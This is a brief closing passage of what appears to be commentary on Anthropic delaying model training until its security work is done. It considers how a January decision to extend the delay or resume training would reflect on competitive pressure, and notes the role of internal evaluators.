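Anthropic's decision in January may be more informative, particularly if a rival has released a stronger model by then. If Anthropic still extends its delay, pressure from rivals that aren't bound to slow down will look weaker than its policies suggest. If it resumes training with its security work unfinished, it may blame the competition. The evaluators now inside the company will be best placed to judge whether the work was unfinished.
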